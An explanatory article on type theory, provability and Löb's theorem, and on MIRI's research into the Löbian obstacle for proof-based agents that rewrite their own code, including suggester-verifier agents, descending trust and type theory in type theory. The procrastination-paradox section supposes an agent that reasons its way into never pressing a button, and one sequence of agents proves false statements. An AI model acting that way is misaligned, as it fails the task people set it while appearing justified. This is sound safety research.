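# Type theory and the verification of agents that reason about themselves

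## What are formal proofs, types and provability?

Type theory is a branch of logic and computer science in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers". In richer versions, types can state theorems and programs serve as their proofs. From about 2013 to 2017, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and their collaborators studied a safety problem that led them to type theory. They imagined a software agent that may rewrite its own code but acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015; HOL stands for higher-order logic) describes the target as a system that can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, and still always satisfy some safety property. Such an agent has to reason about proofs that its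 replacement will find later. A theorem by Kurt Gödel and another by Martin Löb limit how far that reasoning can go.

### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A computer can therefore decide whether a text is a proof.

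The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for 0, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication. Some of its axioms are simple equations, such as x + 0 = x. It also has an induction axiom for every property that the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a formula is one of them is routine. Logicians write F ⊢ A for "the system F proves A".

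Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program can list every theorem of PA by checking every possible proof in turn, so if A has a proof, the program will eventually find it. If A has no proof, the program will search forever, and as long as PA is consistent, no program can determine for every A whether it has a proof.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because the ordinary rules of logic let us derive every sentence from a contradiction. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and "not A" (¬A) is equivalent to A → ⊥, "if A, then a contradiction".

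### Quotation and the provability predicate

Arithmetic is about numbers, so in 1931 Gödel gave every sentence a number, which turns statements about sentences into statements about numbers. His method assigns a number to each symbol and codes each string of symbols as a single number. A proof is a list of sentences, and it is also coded as a single number. The details of the coding hardly matter as long as a machine can translate in both directions. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the number of A.

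The step from A to ⌜A⌝ is quotation. A makes a claim, while ⌜A⌝ is a piece of data that a formula or a program can take apart. Programmers usually quote with syntax trees instead of numbers. In Fallenstein and Kumar's work the expression Suc x, the successor of x, has this quoted form:

`Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)`

The tree records that the expression applies a constant named "Suc", which takes numbers to numbers, to a variable named "x". Suc x is a number, while the tree describes an expression. One can count the variables in the tree, which would make no sense for a number.

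Since proof checking is mechanical, arithmetic can express it. The formula Prf(p, a) holds exactly when p is the number of a proof of the sentence numbered a, and PA can confirm or refute each particular instance. The provability predicate is this formula with "there is a p such that" in front. Applying it to ⌜X⌝ gives a sentence usually written □X and read "X is provable". If X is the sentence "there are infinitely many primes", then □X is about the existence of a certain finite list of formulas rather than about primes.

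Löb isolated three facts about □, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives for PA and which hold for any system F with enough arithmetic:

1. If F ⊢ X, then F ⊢ □X. When a proof exists, F can verify that it is one.
2. F ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Provable sentences combine in the way sentences do.
3. F ⊢ □X → □□X. This is the first fact again, now proved inside F.

Nothing in the list leads from □X back to X.

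### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols:

If F is consistent, then F ⊬ ¬□⊥.

The limit applies only to what F itself can prove. Other systems may well prove that F is consistent. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent, using an induction principle that extends beyond the natural numbers and that PA cannot prove.

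The limit also depends on □ being the natural formula. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a variant on which X counts as provable only if it has a proof and no text earlier in the numbering is a proof of ¬X. For a consistent system, exactly the same sentences are provable under both definitions. Yet *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) shows in a few lines that the system can prove its "consistency" when this is stated with Rosser's predicate. Gödel's theorem does not apply to the variant because it breaks one of Löb's three conditions. The result offers little assurance, because the new consistency sentence is provable almost entirely because of how the variant is worded.

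Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns sentences of the form "if X is provable, then X". One might expect a sensible system to prove all of them. Löb showed that it proves such a sentence only when it already proves X:

If F ⊢ □X → X, then F ⊢ X.

The converse is trivial, since a system that proves X also proves "if P, then X" for any statement P. F can also prove a version of the theorem about itself: □(□X → X) → □X.

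Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that every sequence of numbers built by a certain recipe eventually reaches 0. The theorem is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA also cannot prove the conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds".

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's when X is ⊥. In that case, □⊥ → ⊥ is the same as ¬□⊥, the statement that F is consistent. If F proved this statement, Löb's theorem would give F ⊢ ⊥, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove its own consistency.

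### Consistency, soundness and reflection

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Soundness is a stronger property, which requires everything the system proves to be true. Harrison gives an example of a system, T, that is consistent but not sound. T is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". It is consistent because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But T is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

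Both are properties of a system, whereas a reflection principle is a sentence, or a family of sentences, in a formal language that expresses trust in a system's proofs. Solomon Feferman introduced the term in 1962. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in F's language can define truth for that language, so F's language cannot express "everything F proves is true" as a single sentence. Instead, we write a separate sentence □X → X for each X. The family includes a statement of F's consistency, □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, F can prove □X → X only if it can prove X.

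Adding every sentence "if F proves X, then X" to F as a new axiom gives a system F′ that is strictly stronger than F and proves reflection for F by construction. F′ does not prove reflection for itself, because its own proofs may use the new axioms and Löb's theorem applies to F′ as well. In work published in 1939, Alan Turing studied what happens when this step is repeated.

Extending a system with a statement of trust in itself is safe only if that trust is warranted. T is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if we add reflection for T, or even just the sentence "T is consistent". Because T contains PA, the consistency of T implies the consistency of PA. The extended system therefore proves "PA is consistent", which contradicts T's axiom that PA is inconsistent.

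Trust can also be a rule for accepting X once F has proved □X. Harrison points out that for many systems this rule adds no new theorems. □X means that a number encoding a proof of X exists, so if F proves no false sentences of that simple kind, then whenever it proves □X, it also proves X. But F cannot establish this about itself for every X. It would have to prove □□X → □X for each X, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove □X for each one.

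### Types, and proofs as programs

Logicians first used types to prevent paradoxes. Bertrand Russell used them to rule out the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. *Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) describes how Alonzo Church later adopted the same solution. Church had invented the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, as part of a new logic, but two of his students proved that logic inconsistent. The inconsistency came from applying functions to themselves. In Church's typed version, every term has a type and a function of type A → B accepts only arguments of type A, so a function cannot be applied to itself.

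In 1934 Haskell Curry noticed that if one reads the type A → B as the proposition "A implies B", the types of actual functions are provable propositions. William Howard extended this to the rest of logic in 1969. Under the resulting Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type.

| Logic | Programming |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Type |
| Proof | Program of that type |
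| A implies B | Function from A to B |
| A and B | Pair of an A and a B |
| A or B | Either an A or a B, with a label saying which |
| Contradiction (⊥) | Type with no elements |
| For all x, B(x) | Function that takes each x to an element of B(x) |
| There is an x with B(x) | Pair of an x and an element of B(x) |
| Simplifying a proof | Running a program |
| Gödel number | Syntax tree |
| □X → X | Interpreter |

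Wadler's worked example is the proposition "if B and A, then A and B". Its proof is a program that swaps a pair:

λz. ⟨second z, first z⟩

The λz at the front means "take an input z". The input has type "B and A", so it is a pair whose first component is a B and whose second is an A. The program swaps the two components, which gives an element of "A and B". It is therefore a function from "B and A" to "A and B", as the proposition requires. A type checker checks the proof by confirming that the program has this type, without running it.

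The last two rows of the table come from *Löb's Theorem* (2016), a preprint on proving that theorem in a typed programming language. In the preprint, □X is the type of syntax trees of programs of type X. A reflection principle is then an interpreter, a function of type □X → X that takes a program's syntax tree and returns the value the program computes.

The correspondence fits a stricter logic than the one most mathematicians use. A program of type "A or B" must return a value of type A or a value of type B, labeled to show which it is. No general program does this for "A or not A" for every A, so the logic lacks the law of excluded middle unless one adds it as an axiom.

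### Dependent types, universes and halting

A proposition can be about a particular value, such as "7 is prime", so types must be able to refer to values too. Types that do are called dependent types. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) is the type Aⁿ of lists of exactly n elements of A, where A³ and A⁴ are different types. Similarly, Prime(x) is the type of proofs that x is prime. Dependent types can also specify what a program should do. The division theorem becomes the type of functions that take numbers m and n and a proof that m > 0, and return a quotient q, a remainder r, and proofs that mq + r = n and r < m, so any program of this type divides correctly.

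A universe is a type whose elements are types. Per Martin-Löf, who developed the theory in the 1970s, originally included a type of all types, but Jean-Yves Girard showed that this made the theory inconsistent. Later versions avoid this with a hierarchy of universes, in which the type of numbers belongs to U₀, U₀ belongs to U₁, U₁ belongs to U₂, and no universe belongs to itself. Their close counterparts in set theory are sets so large that they are closed under all the usual constructions. The ordinary axioms of set theory cannot prove that such sets exist, so one has to assume that they do.

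Strong normalisation means that every program in the language halts, whatever order its steps are run in. The typed language rejects the untyped program (λx. x x)(λx. x x), which applies a function to itself and turns back into itself at each step, forever. Logic needs this restriction because a program that can call itself endlessly can have any type, since it never has to produce a value. It would therefore count as a proof of anything, including ⊥. Halting also keeps type checking mechanical, because the checker may need to run programs that occur inside types. Because every program must halt, some computable functions can't be written in the language.

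### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is software that lets people or programs write formal proofs and then checks them. Users have checked proofs of the four-colour theorem and of the correctness of a realistic C compiler this way. Proof assistants are large programs that surely contain bugs, so most are designed so that users need to trust only a small part, the kernel, which alone determines what counts as a theorem.

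Harrison describes the classic design, which Robin Milner and his assistants devised in Edinburgh in the 1970s for a prover called LCF. "Theorem" is a protected data type in the prover's programming language, and only the basic inference rules can create a value of that type. The HOL system of 1995 had eight such rules. Users can build search procedures of any complexity on top of the rules, and nobody has to verify those procedures, because a faulty one may fail to produce a theorem but cannot produce a false one. Users need to trust only the code for the rules and the implementation of the programming language.

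HOL4 and HOL Light belong to this tradition. Their logic is Church's simple type theory with type variables added, so one definition can cover lists of any type. The logic is classical, which means it includes the law of excluded middle. Its types cannot depend on values, so a user shows that a list has n elements by proving a separate theorem about its length. Propositions are terms of a two-valued Boolean type, and a theorem is something the kernel has produced, with no program attached. The logic has a simple interpretation in set theory, where each type is a non-empty set and each term is an element of the set for its type.

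Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use dependent type theory, in which a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type. Checking a proof means type-checking the program, which the system can store and recheck. In Rocq and Lean a small kernel does this checking, while in Agda the entire type checker does it. The types are far more expressive than HOL's, but they make the language harder to describe, since showing that an expression is a well-formed type may require a proof.

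A proof assistant is convenient for studying quotation because one can define the sentences and proofs of a logic as ordinary data and then prove theorems about them. When that logic is the proof assistant's own, there are two copies of it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Fallenstein and Kumar's work, explains that they call the logic they describe inner HOL and the logic in which they describe it outer HOL. "Inner HOL proves A", "outer HOL proves A" and "A is true in every model of inner HOL" are three different claims. A model assigns sets to the types and elements of those sets to the terms so that the axioms are true.

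Kumar, Arthan, Myreen and Owens had earlier proved, in outer HOL, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. This soundness theorem does not contradict Gödel's theorem because it assumes a type rich enough to serve as a universe of sets, which HOL alone cannot prove to exist. Fallenstein and Kumar add that assumption to outer HOL, but inner HOL does not contain it, so nobody can repeat the argument one level down.

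## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not fully trust a successor like itself?

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft called *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered an agent that builds a slightly better version of itself, which builds a slightly better version in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this repeating pattern tiling. An agent that rewrites its own code is a special case, with the old program as parent and the new one as successor. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski also applies the term to properties. A set of properties tiles if, when parent and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them, and safety is the property one would most want to preserve this way.

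James Payor gives a toy version of the problem in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors. But before it accepts Y, X needs some assurance that Y would also take the chocolate and be equally careful about its own successors.

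An agent X that works by proof cannot justify full trust in its successor Y with the obvious argument, which is that Y acts only on proofs, Y's proofs follow the same rules as X's, and so whatever Y proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this failure the Löbian obstacle.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

A parent may not need to trust a simple successor, because it can work out what the successor will do in every situation and check each action. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the example of a military drone that has to obey certain rules of engagement, which existing verification methods might handle. This wouldn't work for an artificial general that has to run a whole war, because it will come up with strategies that nobody expected. If the parent could compute all of the general's decisions in advance, the general wouldn't be any smarter than its parent.

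Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions under this restriction. The usual mathematical model of a rational agent helps little here. In that model, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To plan several moves ahead, the agent typically starts from the last decision and works backwards, computing what its later self would do at every point. MIRI's *New report* points out that the model therefore does not reflect the Vingean principle.

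People can trust machines that they can't predict. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. The corresponding formal rule is that the parent may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). It may prove "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe", but it may not first find out which action the successor will take.

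A proof can establish such a general statement from the successor's code without running it. This is the main reason for studying agents that act on proofs. MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The research agenda adds that engineers already use formal logic when they want very high reliability, as with autopilot software, and that an agent about to make a dangerous change to itself might do the same.

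### The suggester–verifier agent

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) defines a simple agent that acts on proofs. It has a suggester, a verifier and a default action, which could be "do nothing". The suggester is a clever program that nobody has to trust. Given an observation, it returns either an error or an action with a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is at least as good as the default. The verifier is a short, simple program that checks the proof. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives the whole agent in three lines. The agent runs the suggester to get a command and a proof, carries out the command if the verifier accepts the proof, and otherwise carries out the default.

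"At least as good" has a precise meaning here. Let EU(o, a) be the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, and let d be the default action for o. The suggester has to supply a proof of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d).

This sentence is the target theorem. The agent needs only a definition of EU that a proof can refer to, and never needs to compute either side of the theorem. The definition contains nearly everything the agent assumes about the world. We call an action safe if it satisfies the target theorem, but a "safe" action may still turn out badly if the definition of EU is wrong.

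An outside observer can easily see that if everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse than the default, because it takes either the default action or one that T proves to be at least as good. A stupid or even malicious suggester can make the agent miss opportunities, but it cannot get a harmful action past the verifier. LCF-style provers divide the work between search procedures and a kernel in the same way. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a similar proposal for programs that modify themselves, with each modification carrying a proof.

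In Fallenstein and Soares's model, self-modification needs no special rules because an action determines both what the agent does to the outside world and what state the agent is in afterwards. For example, moving a robot arm and keeping the same code is a different action from moving the arm and switching to new code, but both have to meet the same test.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a very similar design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies it as a "proof-carrying gate", meaning that it accepts a change only with a proof attached. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester–verifier agent whose default is to remain one.

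### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose a parent of this kind uses system T and is considering an action b that builds a successor that has the same design and also uses T. To take b, the parent needs a proof in T that b is safe.

Fallenstein and Soares make two assumptions about the environment. First, T proves that the value of b is the average value of the successor's actions over all the observations it might make. This average includes a term for the case where something in the environment interferes with the successor so that it can't observe and act as usual. Second, T proves that if the successor always took its own default action, b would be at least as good as the parent's default. The parent then only has to show that the successor's actual choices are no worse than the successor's default.

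Let S(a) stand for "a is at least as good as the successor's default". Leaving out the observation to keep the lines short, the proof would run as follows:

1. T ⊢ for every a: if the successor takes a, then a is its default or □S(a). The parent can read this off the successor's code, since the verifier lets nothing else through.
2. T ⊢ S(a) when a is the default. Every action is as good as itself.
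3. T ⊢ for every a: □S(a) → S(a). If T proves that an action is good enough, then it is.
4. T ⊢ for every a: if the successor takes a, then S(a). This follows from lines 1 to 3.
5. T ⊢ b is safe. This follows from line 4 and the two assumptions about the environment.

The problem is line 3, a reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(a) → S(a) only for actions for which it already proves S(a). So T can prove line 3 for every a only if it proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's default. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, the default would then have to be the worst possible policy. This is false in any interesting case, so if T proves only true statements, it doesn't prove line 3 for every a, and the parent can't justify building a successor that the parent's designers can see is fine.

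The designers reason outside T, so they can use their belief that T's theorems are true when they decide to switch on the first agent. The parent tries to repeat their argument, but it must reason inside T, where that belief isn't available. One can construct a version of T that has its own reflection principle as an axiom for every sentence, but such a system is inconsistent, so an agent that uses it can find a proof for any action.

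The parent also cannot rule out this possibility for its successor. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* illustrates this with a sequence of agents, each of which must choose whether to continue, quit or explode. A sensible sequence would continue forever. Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a value, from the highest value down, and takes the first action that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves to be worth at least the paired value. Suppose the second agent first considers exploding, paired with a value far above what exploding is really worth. PA can refute the claim that exploding is worth that much, so the agent will explode at this point only if PA also proves the claim, which would make PA inconsistent. For the first agent to be certain that the second won't explode, PA would have to prove its own consistency.

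The obstacle applies to Gödel machines too, and Fallenstein and Soares found that these have a further difficulty. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than its default, which is to carry on as it is. But it can't rule out that its own system is inconsistent, in which case the machine that carried on might accept a proof of anything and, by luck, adopt the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite would be better than carrying on.

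### Descending trust

A stronger system can vouch for a weaker one, so the simplest repair is to give the successor a weaker system than the parent's.

Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus reflection for T₀, T₂ be T₁ plus reflection for T₁, and so on, so that an agent reasoning in one system can trust proofs in the system below it. All of these systems are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of set theory. Logicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

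Kumar and Fallenstein's example starts at T₁₀₀. The parent uses T₁₀₀ and considers a successor whose verifier accepts only T₉₉-proofs. Line 1 of the derivation becomes "the successor's action is its default or T₉₉ proves it good enough". Line 3 becomes "if T₉₉ proves S(a), then S(a)", which is an axiom of T₁₀₀. The parent can therefore complete the proof and build its successor. The successor can build an agent that uses T₉₈, because T₉₉ has the same kind of axiom for T₉₈. After a hundred such steps, the agent in charge uses T₀. It can't build a successor this way, because the sequence has no weaker system and T₀ has no such axiom for its own proofs.

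An agent that rewrote itself once a day would reach this point in a little over three months. In Fallenstein and Soares's model it may get there sooner, because leaving its code unchanged counts as building an identical successor. Whenever the agent justifies an ordinary action whose value depends on what it does later, it has to trust its later self, and it loses a level by doing so.

Starting at a higher finite level only postpones the end, and starting at an infinite level doesn't avoid it. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that uses T_ω can trust each Tₙ, but it has to give its successor one particular Tₙ. Whichever n it chooses is finite, so only finitely many steps remain. The same happens with the larger infinite levels that set theorists use, since every descending sequence of them is finite.

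The successors also get worse at mathematics. For example, PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem, but PA with reflection for PA added can. An agent that moved from the stronger system to PA would lose this theorem and many others. It is odd for self-improvement to require this loss, although the successor could still be much faster or have a far better suggester.

Some recent work accepts a limit on how far trust extends. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses the Löbian obstacle as a constraint on self-improving AI, requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon. Fallenstein and Soares, however, thought descending trust "does not seem particularly satisfactory" but might lead to better ideas.

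### The procrastination paradox

More trust would not necessarily help the agent, even if Löb's theorem allowed it, because an agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares show this with a simple case. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can either press the button, which is its default, or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

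Suppose that this agent trusts its own future proofs completely. It can then reason like this:

1. If I wait now, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good.
2. If I press it then, the button gets pressed.
3. If I have a proof that waiting is just as good, then waiting is just as good, so the button will still get pressed at some point.
4. The button gets pressed in both cases, so I may as well wait.

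The verifier accepts this argument and the agent waits. The same argument is available at every later step, so the agent keeps leaving the button for a later step and never presses it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The third line of the agent's reasoning is the same reflection principle that the parent needed earlier. An agent that uses plain ZFC doesn't have this principle, so its suggester can't complete the argument, and the agent takes its default action, which is to press the button. In this case the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake. Any solution to the obstacle has to allow the harmless rewrites without allowing the agent to wait forever.

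The reasoning doesn't seem to depend much on formal proof, since it only requires an agent to have enough trust in its later self. According to Fallenstein and Soares, versions of it exposed problems in two attempts to overcome the obstacle. One, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, used probabilities instead of proofs.

Descending trust is unsatisfying because the sequence of theories runs out, but for the same reason it avoids the paradox. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can justify waiting if its successor uses T₉₉, and that successor can justify waiting in turn, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot, so it presses the button.

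Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft constructs an endless sequence of consistent systems in which each proves reflection for the next, so T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. If T₀ could prove that each of its own proofs was also valid in T₁ after a change of numbering, it would trust itself and be inconsistent. To prevent this, they attached a condition to each trust axiom. The condition for Tₙ is that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger system, such as set theory. Every system in the sequence can check the condition for any particular n, but none can prove that it holds for all n.

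The result is consistent, but *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) points out that it is unsound. For instance, T₀ proves that the stronger system is inconsistent, which nobody believes when that system is set theory. The button example shows why soundness could not be expected. If each agent in the sequence uses the next system along, each can prove that it is fine to wait for its successor, so the button is never pressed and every agent has proved something false.

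In that note Fallenstein describes a better sequence, which came out of work with Christiano at a MIRI workshop. All of its systems are sound, and each still trusts the next, but only for sentences of the form "for every t, P(t)", where a computer can check P(t) for any given t. "For every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t" has this form if the environment is computable, but "at some time the button gets pressed" does not. An agent can therefore trust an endless series of successors to avoid a disaster, but it can't use the same principle to justify relying on them to press the button.

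Fallenstein and Soares extended this to goals that involve amounts of utility. Let u(a, t) be the utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects at time t if it takes action a now. The agent multiplies it by a discount factor γ(t), and the discount factors have a finite total. To compare a with the default d, the agent has to show that the infinite sum of γ(t)·u(a, t) is at least the infinite sum of γ(t)·u(d, t). This looks too complicated for the restricted kind of trust. But whatever happens after some time m, it can add no more to the first sum than the total of the remaining discount factors. The comparison is therefore equivalent to the following: for all times m and k,

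[sum of γ(t)·u(a, t) up to m] + [sum of γ(t) after m] ≥ [sum of γ(t)·u(d, t) up to k].

If the quantities and the total of the discount factors are rational and computable, a computer can check this for any particular m and k, so the statement has the required form. An agent can then approve an unlimited series of rewrites, but only if its goal gives less and less weight to the distant future, unlike the goal of the agent with the button.

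By July 2015, researchers had schemes that dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the button. Demski, who summarised a MIRI workshop in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, found them unsatisfactory and observed that their flaws were harder to see because the schemes worked on the standard examples.

### Four requirements

Solving two examples is a weak test, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft had set a stricter one by listing four properties that one would want an agent's trust in proofs to have. Descending trust lacks the first and has the other three only for systems further down the sequence.

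**Indefinitely tiling trust** requires that a parent be able to approve a successor that can approve its own successor, and so on without end, without lowering the standard of proof. Descending trust does not meet this requirement, because each generation has a weaker system than the one before and the chain eventually ends.

**Coherent quantified belief** requires that if an agent can prove that it has a proof of φ(n) for every number n, it can also conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. An ordinary system T can't always do this. Let φ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a T-proof of a contradiction". T can show that it proves each of these sentences. If n doesn't encode such a proof, T can prove this by a mechanical check. If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). But saying that φ(n) holds for every n amounts to saying that T is consistent, which T can't prove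 unless it is inconsistent. An agent might likewise know that for each day it could prove a machine safe on that day, but be unable to prove that the machine will always be safe. With descending trust, T₁₀₀ can draw the general conclusion when the individual proofs are in T₉₉, but not when they need the full strength of T₁₀₀.

An agent should have reflective trust, meaning that it can rely on its own reasoning without repeating it. If it learns that it will have found a proof of X by tomorrow, it should be able to accept X today. Löb's theorem rules this out as a general policy for any consistent agent that uses a single formal system. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust its future proofs that use only T₉₉, and these may well be most of its proofs.

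**Naturalistic trust.** The agent and its successors are physical objects, so the agent should be able to reason about them with the tools it uses for everything else. A proof that a computer across the room found by reliable methods should count for as much as one found in the agent's own memory. Dropping this requirement and using one rule for changes inside the agent and another for its effects on the world could avoid the Löbian obstacle, but the boundary is hard to maintain when, for example, the agent adds a new processor to itself. The agent could also easily get around a rule against some internal change by building an external machine to make that change.

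Nik Weaver took up this requirement in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to the draft. Weaver distinguishes between accepting another reasoner's judgement that one particular action is permitted and giving that reasoner general permission to act. General permission is harder to give, because the agent must affirm in advance every such judgement that the other could ever make. With descending trust, an agent that uses T₁₀₀ can do both for a machine that uses T₉₉, but it cannot give general permission to an exact copy of itself.

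## Why did researchers turn to type theory and proof assistants?

Researchers first used pen and paper to work out these schemes for trusting a successor. By 2015 they had begun to write some of them as code. Fallenstein and Kumar described HOL inside the HOL4 prover, and MIRI planned a similar project, "type theory in type theory", in a language with dependent types. MIRI described the plan in *Targets 1 and 2*, a fundraising post from July 2015. If donors gave $500,000, MIRI would hire one or two type theorists to build tools for studying programs that reason about similar programs. Some typed work had already started. In the code repository *lob*, Gross dates the start of one typed formalisation of Löb's theorem to a MIRI workshop in June 2015, where Fallenstein helped.

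### The March 2016 call

MIRI made its fullest case in a March 2016 job advertisement, *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference*. The new researcher would develop theorem provers that can reason about themselves, starting by implementing a strongly typed language within itself. MIRI expected this to take several years but said it did not know how hard the task was.

The parent in the last section has to prove something about its successor, a program that itself contains a proof checker. So MIRI wanted a prover that can construct proofs about software that uses a very similar prover, and it thought no existing prover could do this. In a typed language, the first step toward this is to write programs and proofs that can refer to the type of that language's own programs and proofs.

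An Agda programmer can easily define a type of lists and write functions that work on lists. MIRI wanted to do the same with Agda programs. Given a type of Agda programs, an Agda function could take another Agda program as data, check its type and prove things about it. As of the July 2015 post, MIRI knew of nobody who had written such a type, although there had been "promising first steps".

By March 2016 there were two lines of work to build on, and MIRI found something missing in each. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg had written a self-interpreter, a program that takes the code of any program in its own language and returns that program's result. Their language was F-omega, in which programs can take types as inputs and compute new types from old ones. MIRI considered F-omega too weak a logic. Its types cannot mention values, so it can state general facts about propositions but has no type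 for "7 is prime" or "this program never harms anyone". A commenter on LessWrong, discussing Brown and Palsberg's earlier *Self-Representation in Girard's System U*, made the same complaint about F-omega's simpler relative, System F. (HOL's types cannot mention values either, but HOL states its theorems as terms and so doesn't need them to.)

James Chapman described a dependent type theory inside Agda, but that theory was smaller than Agda and could not describe itself. Methods like his therefore did not give MIRI a language that could represent itself.

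MIRI knew that Gödel's theorems rule out complete success. In the advertisement, it noted that many problems with no fully general solution have mostly general ones, and that people manage to trust their own reasoning in many contexts. The comparison with people is a reason to look for some limited form of self-trust, but a much weaker reason to expect one inside a proof assistant, because people's trust in themselves isn't based on a proof.

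### One language for programs and proofs

A suggester–verifier agent is a program that handles proofs, and so is its successor. Verifying such an agent requires reasoning about both programs and proofs. Dependent type theory uses one language for both, so a description of its programs also describes its proofs, and one type checker checks both.

In HOL, a theorem is not a program that an agent could run. To link theorems to runnable programs, Kumar and Fallenstein used CakeML, a separate programming language with a verified implementation, and a tool that translates definitions from HOL into CakeML and proves each translation correct. They also needed Candle, a theorem prover meant to be verified in the same way but still unfinished in January 2017, and another translation tool to connect HOL to Candle.

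The 2015 work on HOL did not yet include a prover to reason about, as a reviewer noticed and Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. Fallenstein and Kumar had formalised HOL's rules of proof, but they had apparently not written a program inside HOL that checks proofs against those rules. In dependent type theory, researchers would still have to write that program, but they could write and verify it in the same language.

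A shared language makes it easier to say what a successor will do, but it does not remove the Löbian obstacle. If a consistent typed language satisfies Löb's three conditions, nobody can write an interpreter □X → X in it that works for every X. The parent therefore still needs some weaker principle before it can trust the successor's proofs.

The researchers also did not need dependent types to start. They had a practical reason to use HOL, because Kumar was one of its main developers and could change the prover when it caused problems. By September 2016, HOL had caused problems often enough that Soares called the project slow going and blamed "rough edges in HOL".

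### Typed syntax

Dependent types can also exclude ill-formed syntax trees, an advantage that MIRI did not spell out but that the phrase "the type of Agda programs" implies. Fallenstein and Kumar's syntax trees are ordinary data, so one can build a tree that applies Suc, the successor function on numbers, to a truth value. This tree does not represent any HOL expression. Theorems about HOL expressions therefore need the extra assumption that the trees are well formed.

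With dependent types, one can define a type Tm Γ A that contains only the terms of type A, where the context Γ lists the variables a term may use and their types. A tree that applies Suc to a truth value doesn't belong to Tm Γ A for any A, so the faulty expression can't be constructed. Proofs are terms too, so faulty proofs can't be constructed either. Altenkirch and Kaposi, in *Type Theory in Type Theory using Quotient Inductive Types*, described a dependent type theory in this style, with no untyped trees and no separate definition of which trees have a type.

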